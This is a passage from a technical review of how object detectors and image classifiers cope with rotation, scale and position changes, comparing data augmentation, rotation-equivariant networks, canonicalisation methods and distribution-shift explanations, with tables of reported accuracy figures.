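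The reported AP values may actually be recall, the share of objects found. In every row of the results for unchanged photographs, the AP50 and the number of misses per image add up to exactly 1, as in 0.877 and 0.123. This would be expected for recall but a strange coincidence for AP. Recall does not count false alarms, and the detectors trained with extra images produced 22 to 36% more boxes than the baseline, so some of their apparent advantage could come from producing more boxes. If the rotation scores were calculated the same way, this concern applies to them too, though a rise from 0.594 to 0.823 is much larger than the differences on unchanged photographs.

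### Training for the worst angle

Good average accuracy can hide failures at particular angles. Engstrom and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether training can prevent these failures. They trained ImageNet classifiers on transformed whole images and repeated their search over 775 combinations of rotation and shift.

| Training | Original images | One random setting | Worst of 775 settings |
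|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations up to 30° and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Random rotations up to 40° and larger shifts | 66.2% | 67.6% | 33.9% |
| Worst of ten, up to 30° | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst of ten, up to 40° | 74.6% | 71.4% | 50.2% |

Ordinary augmentation, in the second and third rows, improved accuracy at a random setting by 4 or 5 percentage points but barely changed worst-case accuracy. About two thirds of the images still had a setting at which the classifier failed, which a tester who tried only random angles would have missed. Accuracy on the original images also fell by about 10 points.

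Worst-of-ten training is more demanding. For each training image, the procedure is to

1. draw ten random combinations of rotation and shift,
2. run the classifier on all ten transformed images,
3. train only on the one with the highest loss.

Drawing ten random settings for each image instead of one finds rare failures more often. If a classifier fails on an image at 3 of the 775 settings, a single draw hits one of these 0.4% of the time, while ten draws include at least one about 4% of the time. If it fails at a fifth of the settings, the chances are 20% and 89%. In ordinary augmentation, many of the training images also use settings that the classifier already handles well. Using ten draws makes training take roughly six times as long, because the classifier has to process ten versions of each image before it learns from one of them.

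Worst-of-ten training reduced accuracy on original images by at most 1.4 points, although it also used only transformed images. Training on rotated images therefore does not necessarily lead to the 10-point loss seen with ordinary augmentation, and the cause of that loss is unclear.

Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy further by voting. Their system makes several copies of each input image with random rotations of up to 15 degrees and small shifts, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Combined with worst-of-ten training, voting gave a worst-case accuracy of 56%. They compare this with 34% for ordinary augmentation, but that classifier did not use voting. With voting it reached 47%, so the advantage of worst-of-ten training is about 9 points when both systems use voting and about 19 when neither does.

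Even 56% is far below the 76% that a standard classifier achieves on original images. Training a detector this way would also bring back the label problem, because each of the ten versions needs correct boxes. If the new boxes are drawn around the corners of the old ones, the version with the highest loss might be the one with the worst labels, and the detector would then train on those labels.

### Images unlike the training set

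Augmentation also doesn't guarantee invariance on images unlike those in the training set. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance to shifts, where a classifier gives any image and its shifted copy the same label, from partial invariance, where it does so only for images in or similar to its training set. Training on shifted copies favors neither, because the loss depends only on the training images. The same reasoning applies to rotation and scale.

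The ImageNet classifiers tested seem to be only partially invariant. They had trained on shifted copies of images, produced by random cropping, but their predicted labels were stable mainly for photographs that resembled the training set.

Azulay and Weiss also trained three versions of a classifier on the small images of CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one with added images that were shrunk and placed at random on a black background, and one with added images that were enlarged and cropped. They then measured how often a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label at different image sizes. Each form of augmentation helped mainly within the range of sizes it covered, and the networks did not appear to learn a general tolerance for shifts.

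This may explain why the benefit of augmentation varies so much between data sets. Engstrom and colleagues found that training on random rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy from 26% to 96% on handwritten digits and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31% to 33% on ImageNet. A new handwritten 4 looks much like thousands of others in the training set, whereas a new photograph of a dog may differ from all the training photographs in pose, distance, lighting and background. The data sets also differ in image size and number of classes, so this is only one possible explanation.

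If detectors learn in the same way, covering every angle in training is not enough. A detector trained on rotated daytime street scenes could still be unstable when the camera tilts at night, because it has learned to tolerate rotation only in images like those it was trained on. The training set would need rotated and resized examples of every kind of scene the system must handle, including unusual ones, which are the hardest to collect.

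## Can the network or its input be designed to remove the sensitivity?

Training on rotated images mainly teaches a detector to tolerate rotation in images like those in its training set, whereas a symmetry built into the network applies to every image. Designers can build in quarter turns exactly, but other angles and changes of scale only approximately. On ordinary test sets, detectors with built-in symmetries usually score only a point or two higher than conventional ones, though they can be much smaller.

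### Blurring before subsampling

In 2019 Richard Zhang added blurring, the usual remedy for aliasing, to the downsampling layers of neural networks. When a stride of 2 keeps only the even positions, a sharp response of 1 disappears if it moves from position 4 to position 5. Blurring first with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ spreads the response over three positions, so the network keeps 0.5 at position 4 before the move and 0.25 at each of positions 4 and 6 after it. The response no longer disappears, but its peak halves, which can still lower a detector's score.

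In Manfredi and Wang's test, blurring in the backbone of Faster R-CNN (the part that computes the feature maps) narrowed the one-pixel gap in AP50 from 6.4 to 4.6 points. Two thirds of the narrowing came from the best score falling from 62.1 to 60.9, while the worst score rose only from 55.7 to 56.3. Blurring therefore made the detector more consistent but did little for its worst case. The ordinary AP50 hardly changed (59.0 before, 58.7 after). They also report a narrower gap for RetinaNet, but that result is unusable because the stated gap is 3.4 points, while the printed extremes, 51.4 and 58.6, are 7.2 points apart.

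Blurring adds little computation, but developers have to retrain the detector. It does not guarantee robustness even to shifts in position, and it does not help a network recognise an object at an unfamiliar angle.

### Filters at several angles

A rotation-equivariant network applies rotated copies of each filter, so once it learns a pattern at one angle, it can detect that pattern at the others. For example, it could apply a 3×3 edge filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row, along with copies rotated clockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The table shows the responses at an edge, with negative values set to zero.

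| Image | 0° copy | 90° copy | 180° copy | 270° copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge with the dark side on the left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same image turned clockwise by 90° | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

When the image turns, the response moves to the next copy. If Fₖ(x) is the feature map from the copy turned by k quarter turns, and R is a clockwise quarter turn, then

Fₖ(Rx) = R Fₖ₋₁(x),

where the copy before k = 0 is k = 3. This is the equation f(Tx) = T′f(x) with a T′ that does two things: it turns each map, and it moves each map one place along the list. The filters in later layers have to follow the same pattern, so their copies differ in both the angle of the weights and the order of the maps they read.

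Taking the largest of the four responses gives 3 for both images. This provides the invariance needed for a class label but discards the angle needed for a rotatable box.

*ReDet* (Han, Ding et al., 2021) is an early aerial detector of this kind. It uses eight copies of each filter, spaced 45 degrees apart, so an object at 60 degrees lies between two copies. ReDet estimates the object's angle and divides it by 45, which gives 1.33. It then shifts the list of feature maps by one place and mixes each map with the next in the proportions 0.67 and 0.33. The result approximates the features of the same object at zero degrees, but the equation gives no guarantee between the built-in angles. On the aerial images of DOTA-v1.5, this step raised AP50 from 65.99 to 66.86, while keeping only the largest response lowered it to 64.60.

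More angles are not always better. Han and colleagues compared backbones with different numbers of built-in angles:

| Built-in angles | AP50 on DOTA-v1.5 | Classification accuracy on ImageNet | Size of backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (conventional) | 65.03 | 76.55% | 103 MB |
| 4 | 65.43 | 72.81% | 24 MB |
| 8 | 66.86 | 71.20% | 12 MB |
| 16 | 64.36 | 61.60% | 6 MB |

They kept the number of feature maps constant to limit computation, so a network with 16 angles has only a sixteenth as many different filters, which probably explains its poor results. They attribute the whole gain of 1.83 points at eight angles to the backbone, but their other figures suggest that nearly half of it came from the mixing step.

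The accuracy of the boxes sometimes improved more than the detection rate. On a set of ship images, AP50 rose only from 90.18 to 90.46, but AP75 rose from 80.48 to 89.46. Ships are long and narrow, so a small error in the angle of a box greatly reduces its IoU.

### Does the symmetry have to be exact?

Downsampling can break the equation even for quarter turns. A stride of 2 on a row of six positions keeps positions 1, 3 and 5. If a rotation reverses the row, the network keeps what used to be positions 6, 4 and 2. With five positions, it keeps 1, 3 and 5 in either direction. Wu and colleagues therefore add a layer with a 4×4 filter before each downsampling step, which reduces six positions to five, and the downsampling step still produces three.

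They call their detector, MessDet, strictly equivariant with these layers and approximately equivariant without them. Even the strict version is exactly equivariant only for quarter turns, because a 45-degree turn does not map the pixel grid onto itself. The table shows AP50 scores on three sets of aerial images for both versions and for RTMDet, the conventional detector on which they based the design.

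| Detector | Weights | DOTA-v1.0 | DOTA-v1.5 | DIOR-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTMDet | 52.3 million | 78.85 | 71.80 | 66.86 |
| MessDet, approximate | 15.3 million | 78.45 | 72.38 | 67.42 |
| MessDet, strict | 18.1 million | 79.12 | 73.14 | 68.19 |

Exact symmetry added 0.7 to 0.8 points. The gain is more likely to have come from the symmetry than from the extra layers, because RTMDet's AP50 fell slightly, from 77.34 to 77.10, when the researchers added the same layers to it. However, differences this small can also arise by chance between training runs.

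The strict version needs 51% more computation than the approximate one. It processes 25 images a second instead of 38 and takes 10.5 hours to train instead of 7.7. Both versions have fewer weights than RTMDet, but neither is faster, because the network applies each filter at eight angles.

Every other component must also preserve the symmetry. Many detectors, for example, use channel attention, which multiplies each feature map by a weight that depends on the image. The equation would not hold if the eight copies of a filter received different weights, so MessDet uses the same weight for all eight.

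AP on ordinary test images measures robustness to rotation only indirectly. Wu and colleagues also rotated whole images from the DOTA-v1.0 validation set. RTMDet's AP fell even at multiples of 90 degrees, where no image detail is lost, while MessDet's was more stable. They show the result only in a chart.

### Filters at several sizes

A scale-equivariant network applies each filter at several sizes. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) derives the rule behind this. For an image h, a filter Ψ and an enlargement by the factor s,

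[Tₛh ∗ Ψ](u, v) = s² [h ∗ T₁⸝ₛΨ](u/s, v/s),

where ∗ is convolution, Tₛ enlarges its input by the factor s, and T₁⸝ₛ shrinks it by the same factor. If the image doubles in size, the filter's response is four times what a half-size copy of the filter would give on the original image, at the corresponding position. A network that has both filters and corrects for the factor of four will find the same pattern at either size.

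Scale is harder to build in than rotation. Four quarter turns return a filter to its original orientation, but repeated enlargement never returns it to its original size, so a network with filters at one, two and four times the original size has no copy for a pattern that outgrows the largest. The rule also assumes a continuous image, whereas shrinking a real image destroys detail. Computation and memory use also rise quickly. A 3×3 filter enlarged to four times its width covers 12×12 positions, or 144 instead of 9, and each size adds another set of feature maps to memory. Image pyramids such as SNIP's avoid large filters but are slow.

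*Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* applies the idea to detectors that estimate an object's distance from a single image. These detectors need size information, because a car that appears smaller is usually farther away. The paper argues that the constraint makes distance estimates generalise better.

The rule covers only changes that affect the whole image equally. A pedestrian walking toward the camera grows in the image while the buildings stay the same size. Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* that such changes cannot always be undone, since a growing object may hide another. They approximate these changes by stretching some parts of the image and shrinking others while keeping its edges fixed. For example, the left half might expand to 70% of the width and the right half shrink to 30%, which gives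 local scale factors of 1.4 and 0.6. Their network estimates such a distortion at several layers and reverses it in the feature maps.

One study tested classifiers on ImageNet photographs after cutting out the main object, resizing it by factors from 0.7 to 1.3, and pasting it back. The average accuracy of one transformer, Swin, rose from 77.9% to 78.3%. The accuracy gap between objects at their original size and at 0.7 times that size shrank from 4.9 to 4.6 percentage points, so most of the sensitivity remained. The gain was larger on images of three handwritten digits, where accuracy rose from 94.3% to 96.9% with only 6,000 training images, but neither test involved a detector.

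### Correcting the image first

Another approach, called canonicalisation, leaves the detector unchanged. The system estimates how the image has been transformed, undoes the transformation, runs the detector, and transforms the boxes to match the original image. If g is the estimated transformation of image x, the output is

F(x) = T_g f(T_g⁻¹ x).

The whole system is equivariant if rotating the image changes the estimate g by exactly the same angle, so turning the image by another 90 degrees adds 90 degrees to g.

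One way to make the output invariant to rotation is to score every candidate rotation of the image and keep the best. A photograph and its quarter-turned copy have the same four candidates, so the same one is chosen for both unless two tie. But Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) caution in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* that an invariant output need not be correct. If the scoring always prefers the upside-down version, the detector performs equally badly at every angle.

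FoCAL chooses the version of an image that two large pretrained models score as most typical: CLIP, which matches images with text, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. With rotations in steps of 45 degrees, it improved the classification of ImageNet photographs by up to 11% compared with a correction network trained on other data. The study also tested SAM, which outlines the object inside a given box. SAM received the correct box as input, so this test does not show whether a detector would have found the object.

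The amount of computation grows with the number of candidates, because FoCAL creates and scores each one. Searches over several kinds of change at once typically take 50 to 100 evaluations. A system could save time by correcting only images that appear tilted, and in a preliminary test Singhal and colleagues distinguished upright from other images with 95% accuracy.

*Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) comes closer to detection. It puts a small correction network in front of Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object, and trains only the added network. According to the paper, performance on the original COCO photographs stays about the same. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) uses a conventional network for the correction, which makes this step twice as fast. Both papers average the scores over four quarter turns, so the results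 don't show performance at the worst angle. With only these four choices, the system would also leave a 40-degree camera tilt uncorrected, because zero is the nearest option.

A spatial transformer learns to correct the image without being told the true angle. A small network outputs the numbers that define a rotation, scaling, shift and shear, the system resamples the image using them, and training adjusts the whole system to reduce classification errors. In *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025) explain that the network can fail by squashing the image into a line or shrinking the object until it is invisible. They prevent this by limiting each number to a fixed range. Their network also outputs a spread for each estimate, and a wide spread can indicate that the right correction is unclear. Spatial transformers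 do not guarantee equivariance. Schmidt and colleagues also worked with classifiers rather than detectors.

A roll sensor measures the camera's angle without using the picture, so darkness and unfamiliar scenes do not affect it. But in a smoothly banked turn, an accelerometer can read almost zero roll although the horizon is tilted, so a drone also needs a gyroscope. The sensor cannot correct for an object's size because it measures only the camera's motion.

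All these methods straighten the whole image, which helps when the camera has rolled to one side. They keep each object's angle relative to its scene, so a 6 in a house number can still be told apart from a 9. For the same reason, they do not help with an overturned chair in an upright room.

### When the estimate is wrong

A wrong angle does not by itself misplace the boxes, because the system turns the image one way and the boxes back by the same amount. The harm is that the detector receives a tilted image. (At oblique angles, the system still has to convert the returned boxes to upright ones, with the same loss of precision as in augmentation.)

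If a detector finds 80% of objects in upright images and 50% in tilted ones, and the correction fails to straighten, or wrongly tilts, 5% of images, the system finds 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 78.5% of the objects, however often the camera is tilted. Without correction, the detector would find more than that if fewer than 5% of the images were tilted, so correction helps only if the camera is tilted more often than the tilt estimate is wrong.

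When Rahman and colleagues tried to correct for scale by choosing one of 64 possible stretches for the whole input image, Swin's average accuracy on the resized objects fell from 77.9% to 74.7%.

Running the detector on several transformed copies of an image and merging the results avoids relying on one estimate. Manfredi and Wang did this with four copies shifted by up to one pixel. They shifted the boxes back and removed duplicates with non-maximum suppression. AP, averaged over IoU thresholds, rose from 36.5 to 36.7 for RetinaNet, from 37.6 to 38.4 for Faster R-CNN, and from 34.6 to 35.6 for CenterNet. Detection took four times as long. They did not test whether the merged output was more stable. Because suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, a confident false alarm in one copy can survive even if the detector does not produce it in the other three.

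### Built-in symmetry or more data?

Advocates of built-in symmetry argue that it beats augmentation because the network does not have to learn each angle separately. Others reply that a large model learns enough of the symmetry from its training data. Han and colleagues provide a direct comparison on DOTA-v1.5, using smaller backbones than in their main tests:

| Detector | Added rotations in training | Training time | AP50 |
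|---|---|---|---|
| ReDet | No | 8 hours | 62.62 |
| Conventional | Yes | 11 hours | 64.07 |
| ReDet, with about as many weights as the conventional detector | No | 13 hours | 66.66 |
| Conventional, trained for twice as long | Yes | 22 hours | 67.34 |

The detector with built-in symmetry scored 2.6 points higher than a conventional detector with a similar number of weights, and took slightly longer to train. The conventional detector scored higher when its training was doubled. These results support the argument that built-in symmetry reduces the training needed, but not the argument that augmentation cannot reach the same accuracy. The comparison does not include ReDet with both longer training and added rotations, which might have scored highest.

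A preliminary experiment by Singhal and colleagues suggests that augmentation and FoCAL work well together. A small classifier reached 72.0% accuracy on images at eight angles with augmentation alone, 72.1% with FoCAL alone, and 73.2% with both.

Networks learn some symmetry when fitting the data requires it. The approximate version of MessDet became more equivariant as it trained on DOTA. Wu and colleagues see this as proof that aerial detection benefits from equivariance, but they also rotated the training images at random, which would push any network toward equivariance.

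The reply is less convincing for ordinary photographs, because most of them are upright no matter how many are collected. Singhal and colleagues give examples in which SAM outlines sideways objects incorrectly despite its very large training set. Even the best classifier in Abbas and Deny's test lost accuracy on unusual poses.

Benchmark accuracy also doesn't measure the main advantage of exact symmetry, which is that it holds even for scenes unlike any in the training set. If a strictly equivariant detector finds a car in an unfamiliar night scene, it will also find the car when the image is rotated by 90 degrees. That is useful for satellite images, but a camera on a road vehicle usually rolls by only a few degrees. Those angles fall between the rotations built into the network, so its robustness to them also depends on what it learned from data.

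## Is this sensitivity a case of distribution-shift failure?

This sensitivity is only partly a result of distribution shift. Detectors lose average accuracy on rotated objects largely because their training photographs are upright, which is an ordinary distribution-shift failure. But a model can produce different outputs for two versions of one image even when each version is as common in training as in use, which distribution shift cannot explain. Training on one kind of change also does little to improve robustness to other kinds, so a detector's results under rotation poorly predict its results in fog or under any other change its developers did not foresee.

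### What counts as a shift

Let x be an image and y its correct output, meaning the classes and boxes of the objects in it. Covariate shift is the kind of distribution shift in which the images change but the rule that links an image to its correct output does not:

p_use(x) ≠ p_train(x), while p_use(y | x) = p_train(y | x).

The term p(x) is the frequency of each image, and p(y | x) is the rule for labeling it. If a detector trained in sunshine has to work in fog, the images look different, but the right box for a car is still the tightest one around it.

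A rolling camera mostly fits this definition. Suppose the training images are upright and the camera in use turns each of them by some angle θ. The detector then receives T_θx, and the correct output is T′_θy, with the same classes and turned boxes. Its average loss in use is

R_use = E[L(f(T_θx), T′_θy)],

where L measures how wrong an output is and E averages over images and angles. The box coordinates change, but in a known way, so testers can compute most of the new labels from the old ones.

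House numbers are an exception. In a close-up that shows only the digit, a 6 photographed with an upside-down camera has the shape that was labeled 9 in training. The correct label for that shape has changed, so no amount of training on upright images could prepare a detector for this change.

Research on unknown shifts uses a looser definition. *GIFT* (2026), a method for training detectors for unfamiliar conditions, trains on one distribution P_s and aims for a low average loss on any unseen distribution P_t that differs from it. The method assumes the developer does not know P_t in advance, although for rotation the developer can specify it.

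### Average loss and disagreement

Both definitions concern averages over many images, so they do not cover a model that treats two versions of the same image differently. To separate the two problems, let e(x, θ) be 1 if the model is wrong on image x at angle θ, and 0 if it is right. The average error R(θ) is the mean of e over all images. The disagreement D(θ, φ) is the share of images on which the model is right at one of the two angles and wrong at the other. Then

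|R(θ) − R(φ)| ≤ D(θ, φ),

because only images whose result changes can move the average, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. A loss in average accuracy therefore always involves disagreement, but there can be a lot of disagreement with no average loss.

For example, suppose a model has an error of 10% at each of ten angles. The average does not change with the angle, yet the share of images that fail somewhere depends on how the errors at different angles are related:

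| Errors at the ten angles | Images wrong at one or more angles | Disagreement between two angles |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same images | 10% | 0% |
| Independent of each other | 65% | 18% |
| On different images at every angle | 100% | 20% |

In the middle row, the detector is right about an image at all ten angles with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so it fails at least once on 65% of images.

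Real errors are far from independent. The standard ImageNet classifier that Engstrom and colleagues tested was right on 63.4% of images at one random combination of rotation and shift. It would have been right at all ten random combinations for about 1% of images if its errors were independent, and for 63.4% if it always failed on the same images. The measured value was 47.8%. Many images are evidently hard at every angle, so the 65% in the example should not be read as an estimate for real models.

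### Three explanations

On one view, sensitivity to rotation is an ordinary distribution-shift failure. People photograph chairs upright, so detectors learn upright chairs and fail on sideways ones. If so, adding sideways chairs to the training set should remove the failure, and outputs should be stable on images like those in the training set.

Another view is that the failure comes from the network's design. Subsampling, padding and sharp cut-offs can make the output change after a one-pixel shift, whatever the training images. If so, the failure should also occur on images similar to the training images, and changing the design should help more than adding data.

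Engstrom and colleagues treat the sensitivity as a worst-case problem, related to adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail, usually by changing many pixel values by tiny amounts. The quantity of interest is then the worst-case error,

E[max e(x, θ)],

where the maximum runs over all angles in the permitted range. This equals the average error under the most harmful shift possible, in which somebody who knows the model picks the worst angle for each image. Cameras do not tilt that way, so one can object that the measure exaggerates the danger. On the other hand, a banking drone films the same car at dozens of angles, and a single miss may matter. If rotation failures and adversarial examples have the same cause, a defence against one should also help against the other.

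These explanations do not exclude each other, but they make different predictions, and experiments have tested several of them.

### Adding rotation to the training set

Retraining the detector YOLO26M with rotated objects removed more than half of its loss on them, which supports the first explanation. Engstrom and colleagues' results show how much sensitivity remains in classifiers after such training. In the table, a setting is a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to about 10% of the image size.

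| Training | Original images | One random setting | Worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 50.6% |

The second classifier was trained on the same range of settings used in the test, so the test angles and positions involved no distribution shift. It was more accurate at a random setting than on the original images, so by that comparison rotating and moving the images no longer reduced its average accuracy. But its accuracy still dropped by 18 percentage points between one random setting and the worst of ten, slightly more than the 16 points for the standard classifier. At least 18% of the images must therefore have been classified correctly at some settings and incorrectly at others, which a lack of rotated training images cannot explain.

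The average loss remained by some standards. Accuracy on original images fell by 10 points, which lowered the baseline for comparison, and 68.6% is still 7 points below the standard classifier's accuracy on upright images. Training can reduce the disagreement, since worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy a great deal. This seems to require training that targets each image's bad angles, because matching the overall range of angles barely reduced the disagreement.

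### Images like those in the training set

The second explanation predicts instability even without a distribution shift, and classifiers show it. When Azulay and Weiss cropped ordinary test photographs in the same way as the training images, a one-pixel movement still changed the predicted label for roughly 5 to 14% of them. Moving COCO photographs by one pixel also changed detectors' results, although COCO contains objects at almost every position.

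However, the instability is concentrated in unusual photographs, which gives the first explanation some support too. Azulay and Weiss found that three networks had similar rates of label change on photographs that were equally similar to the training set. They attribute this to bias in the photographs all three had learned from. Adding blur to the networks did not remove the pattern, and the labels of the least typical photographs still changed in up to 20% of cases.

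An unusual photograph is still part of the training distribution if such photographs are equally rare in training and in use. Failures on it are then by definition not shift failures, even if they have the same cause, too few similar training images. A shift can make these failures much more common. Suppose a one-pixel movement changes the label for 1% of typical photographs and 30% of unusual ones. If 5% of photographs are unusual, the label changes for about 2.5% of all photographs. If half are unusual in use, the rate for the same model is 15.5%.

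Something similar may apply to detectors. Zlotnikov and colleagues took 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs and sorted them into five equal groups by how strongly each object's class is associated with its type of scene. Compared with the middle group, AP was 23 to 35% lower in the group with the weakest association and 6 to 14% lower in the group with the strongest, depending on the detector. A simple shortage of examples does not explain the second drop. The groups contain different objects, so size or occlusion could account for some of these differences.

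There is less evidence about rotation. Ordinary photographs include small tilts, but no detector study described so far has tested whether such tilts change the output. Aerial images provide a better test because they have no obvious upright direction. Wu and colleagues found that a conventional detector lost AP when they rotated the DOTA validation images by quarter turns. If those images had no preferred direction, AP should have stayed about the same, so they may have a hidden one, for example because shadows tend to fall the same way.

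### From one geometric change to another

If rotation failures came from a general weakness, such as relying too much on an object's usual surroundings, training a detector to handle one change should also help it handle others. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested this by evaluating each retrained version of YOLO26M on five changes: rotating, shrinking, enlarging or moving the object, and replacing its background with that of another place.

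They averaged each version's relative AP (rAUC, where 1 means no loss) over the four changes it had not trained on. Training with swapped backgrounds gave the highest average, a reported 0.113 above that of the detector trained without extra images. They concluded that background swapping generalises most broadly and that training on geometric changes mostly makes results on other changes worse.

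This conclusion rests on an unequal comparison. The baseline detector's average, 0.767, covers all five changes, including swapped backgrounds, on which it scored only 0.346. The average for the detector trained on swapped backgrounds excludes that change, and excluding it would have raised any detector's average. The last two columns of the table compare each version with the baseline on the same four changes.

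| Extra training images | rAUC on the other four changes | Reported gain, in points | Baseline on the same four | Gain on the same four, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped background | 0.879 | +11.3 | 0.872 | +0.7 |
| Rotated object | 0.814 | +4.7 | 0.810 | +0.4 |
| Enlarged object | 0.692 | −7.5 | 0.684 | +0.8 |
| Moved object | 0.727 | −4.0 | 0.713 | +1.4 |
| Shrunken object | 0.741 | −2.6 | 0.755 | −1.4 |

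Rotation training raised the score on rotated objects by 23 points. On changes it had not trained on, no version gained or lost more than 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

The effect of rotation training varied by type of change, which the averages don't show. It raised the relative score on moved objects from 0.981 to 1.021 and on shrunken ones from 0.815 to 0.831, but lowered it on enlarged ones from 1.098 to 1.057. The relative score divides a detector's AP on changed photographs by its AP on unchanged ones, so the drop may reflect better detection in unchanged photographs rather than worse detection of enlarged objects. On swapped backgrounds, rotation training had almost no effect (0.348 against 0.346).

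Training on one kind of change helps somewhat with similar ones. All the versions trained on shrunken, enlarged or moved objects did better on rotated ones, by 2.5 to 6.1 points. Engstrom and colleagues' classifiers show the same tendency. Standard ImageNet training includes random crops, which move and resize the image but do not rotate it. Adding these crops raised accuracy from 70.8% to 76.0% on original images and from 34.2% to 45.0% at the worst rotation, a gain about twice as large.

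Yet robustness can also be specific to training details that seem unimportant. Rotating an image leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with either black or a reflection of the nearby content. Classifiers trained with one kind of filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other. Choosing the filling at random for each training image roughly restored the better accuracy for both fillings.

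### Adversarial examples

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether pixel-level adversarial training, a defence against adversarial examples, protects against rotation. This method uses a gradient search to change each pixel of a training image by up to a small fixed amount in a way that raises the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the changed image.

| Images | Training | Original images | One random setting | Worst of 775 settings |
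|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Pixel-level adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel-level adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |

The defence did not usefully improve robustness. On handwritten digits, it greatly reduced worst-case accuracy, mainly because of position shifts. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 34.1% for position shifts alone but hardly changed for rotation alone (71.0% before, 72.0% after). On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy rose slightly for the combined test but fell from 24.7% to 21.0% for rotation alone.

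When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. If both kinds of change exploited the same weakness, they would probably cause errors on many of the same images, and combining them would do little more damage than the stronger one alone. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate. They tested this only on small images, not on ImageNet or with detectors.

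The comparison with adversarial examples is useful for measurement, since both call for worst-case accuracy, but it helps little in finding causes or remedies. The practical risk also differs, because harmful pixel changes are unlikely to arise without an attacker, while a camera can tilt without one. For most images, only a few of the 775 settings caused an error, but a significant fraction failed at 20% of them or more, and a tilting camera would soon reach one of those settings.

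### Natural shifts

The tests described so far used artificial changes. The most extensive evidence on natural changes comes from *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which uses 6,782 internet images of COCO's 80 object classes. The images show the objects in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade models. Faster R-CNN's AP was 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on this set.

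Detectors that score higher on COCO usually also score higher on COCO-O, so the raw score does not show whether a method improves robustness in particular. Mao and colleagues fitted a line to the results of 11 classic detectors and defined effective robustness as the distance from it:

effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO.

A detector with an AP of 40 on COCO is expected to reach 18 on COCO-O, so a score of 20 gives it an effective robustness of +2.

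Training at several image sizes, which is meant to help with changes of scale, raised effective robustness by only 0.26 for Faster R-CNN and 0.43 for RetinaNet. Adversarial training gave mixed results. Det-AdvProp, which trains on adversarial images mainly to raise ordinary accuracy, increased the effective robustness of the detector EfficientDet-D1 by 0.70, to 4.56. RobustDet, a version of the detector SSD trained to resist attacks, scored 13.7 on COCO-O, against 18.7 for ordinary SSD. It also scored lower on COCO (31.0 against 42.0), and both detectors kept about 44% of their COCO score. This kind of adversarial training therefore seems to have lowered accuracy in general without affecting robustness to these shifts, although Mao and colleagues take RobustDet's COCO-O score as a sign that attack-resistant detectors generalise poorly.

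Training on images that resembled the test images helped much more. Many COCO-O images are drawings or paintings. Faster R-CNN trained on photographs redrawn in artistic styles reached 20.4 on COCO-O, although its COCO score fell by 1.3 points.

Large and varied pretraining may be an exception to this pattern, since it appears to help with many shifts at once. The best detector on COCO-O was built on EVA, a very large vision model, though Mao and colleagues caution that such models may have seen similar images in training. *GIFT* tested detectors on street photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and an ordinary Faster R-CNN reached an average AP50 of 15.4. With a frozen backbone from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a very large data set, it reached 29.3, while the score on clean images rose only from 42.2 to 44.0. In Abbas and Deny's tests of unusual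 poses, the best classifiers had also trained on hundreds of millions of images or more.

Robustness to rotation could therefore correlate with robustness to other shifts across models with different pretraining, even though training on rotated images does not improve robustness to those other shifts. It is unclear whether the two correlate in detectors. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that all of their detectors lost about half of their AP on COCO-O, between 49.6 and 50.8%. The rise in missed objects under the study's own changes varied much more, from 23.5 to 71.8%. But with so few detectors and so little variation on COCO-O, the comparison cannot rule out a relationship.

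Standard corruption tests cannot fill the gap, because they include few geometric changes and their averages mostly reflect noise, blur and weather. Of the 15 corruptions in *GIFT*, one (elastic transform) warps the image locally and none rotates it. Elastic transform reduced the ordinary detector's AP50 only from 42.2 to 40.1, while one kind of noise reduced it to 0.5. A method that raised the average over all corruptions from 15.4 to 21.8 barely changed the score under elastic transform (40.2).

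Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that two programs widely used for "Gaussian blur" in such tests produce different amounts of blur at the same nominal level. In the elastic transform, levels 1 and 2 distort the image more than levels 3 to 5 by standard measures of image difference. The usual procedure also leaves the bounding boxes unchanged when the image is distorted, so part of any drop in score comes from wrong labels. Becker and colleagues argue that a detector that handles artificial blur may still fail when a real lens is out of focus. They found that simulated camera faults caused abrupt failures unlike those in the usual tests, but they did not measure whether a good score on artificial changes predicts a good score on natural ones. That question remains open, and there is hardly any evidence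 for rotation.

### Rotation and unknown shifts

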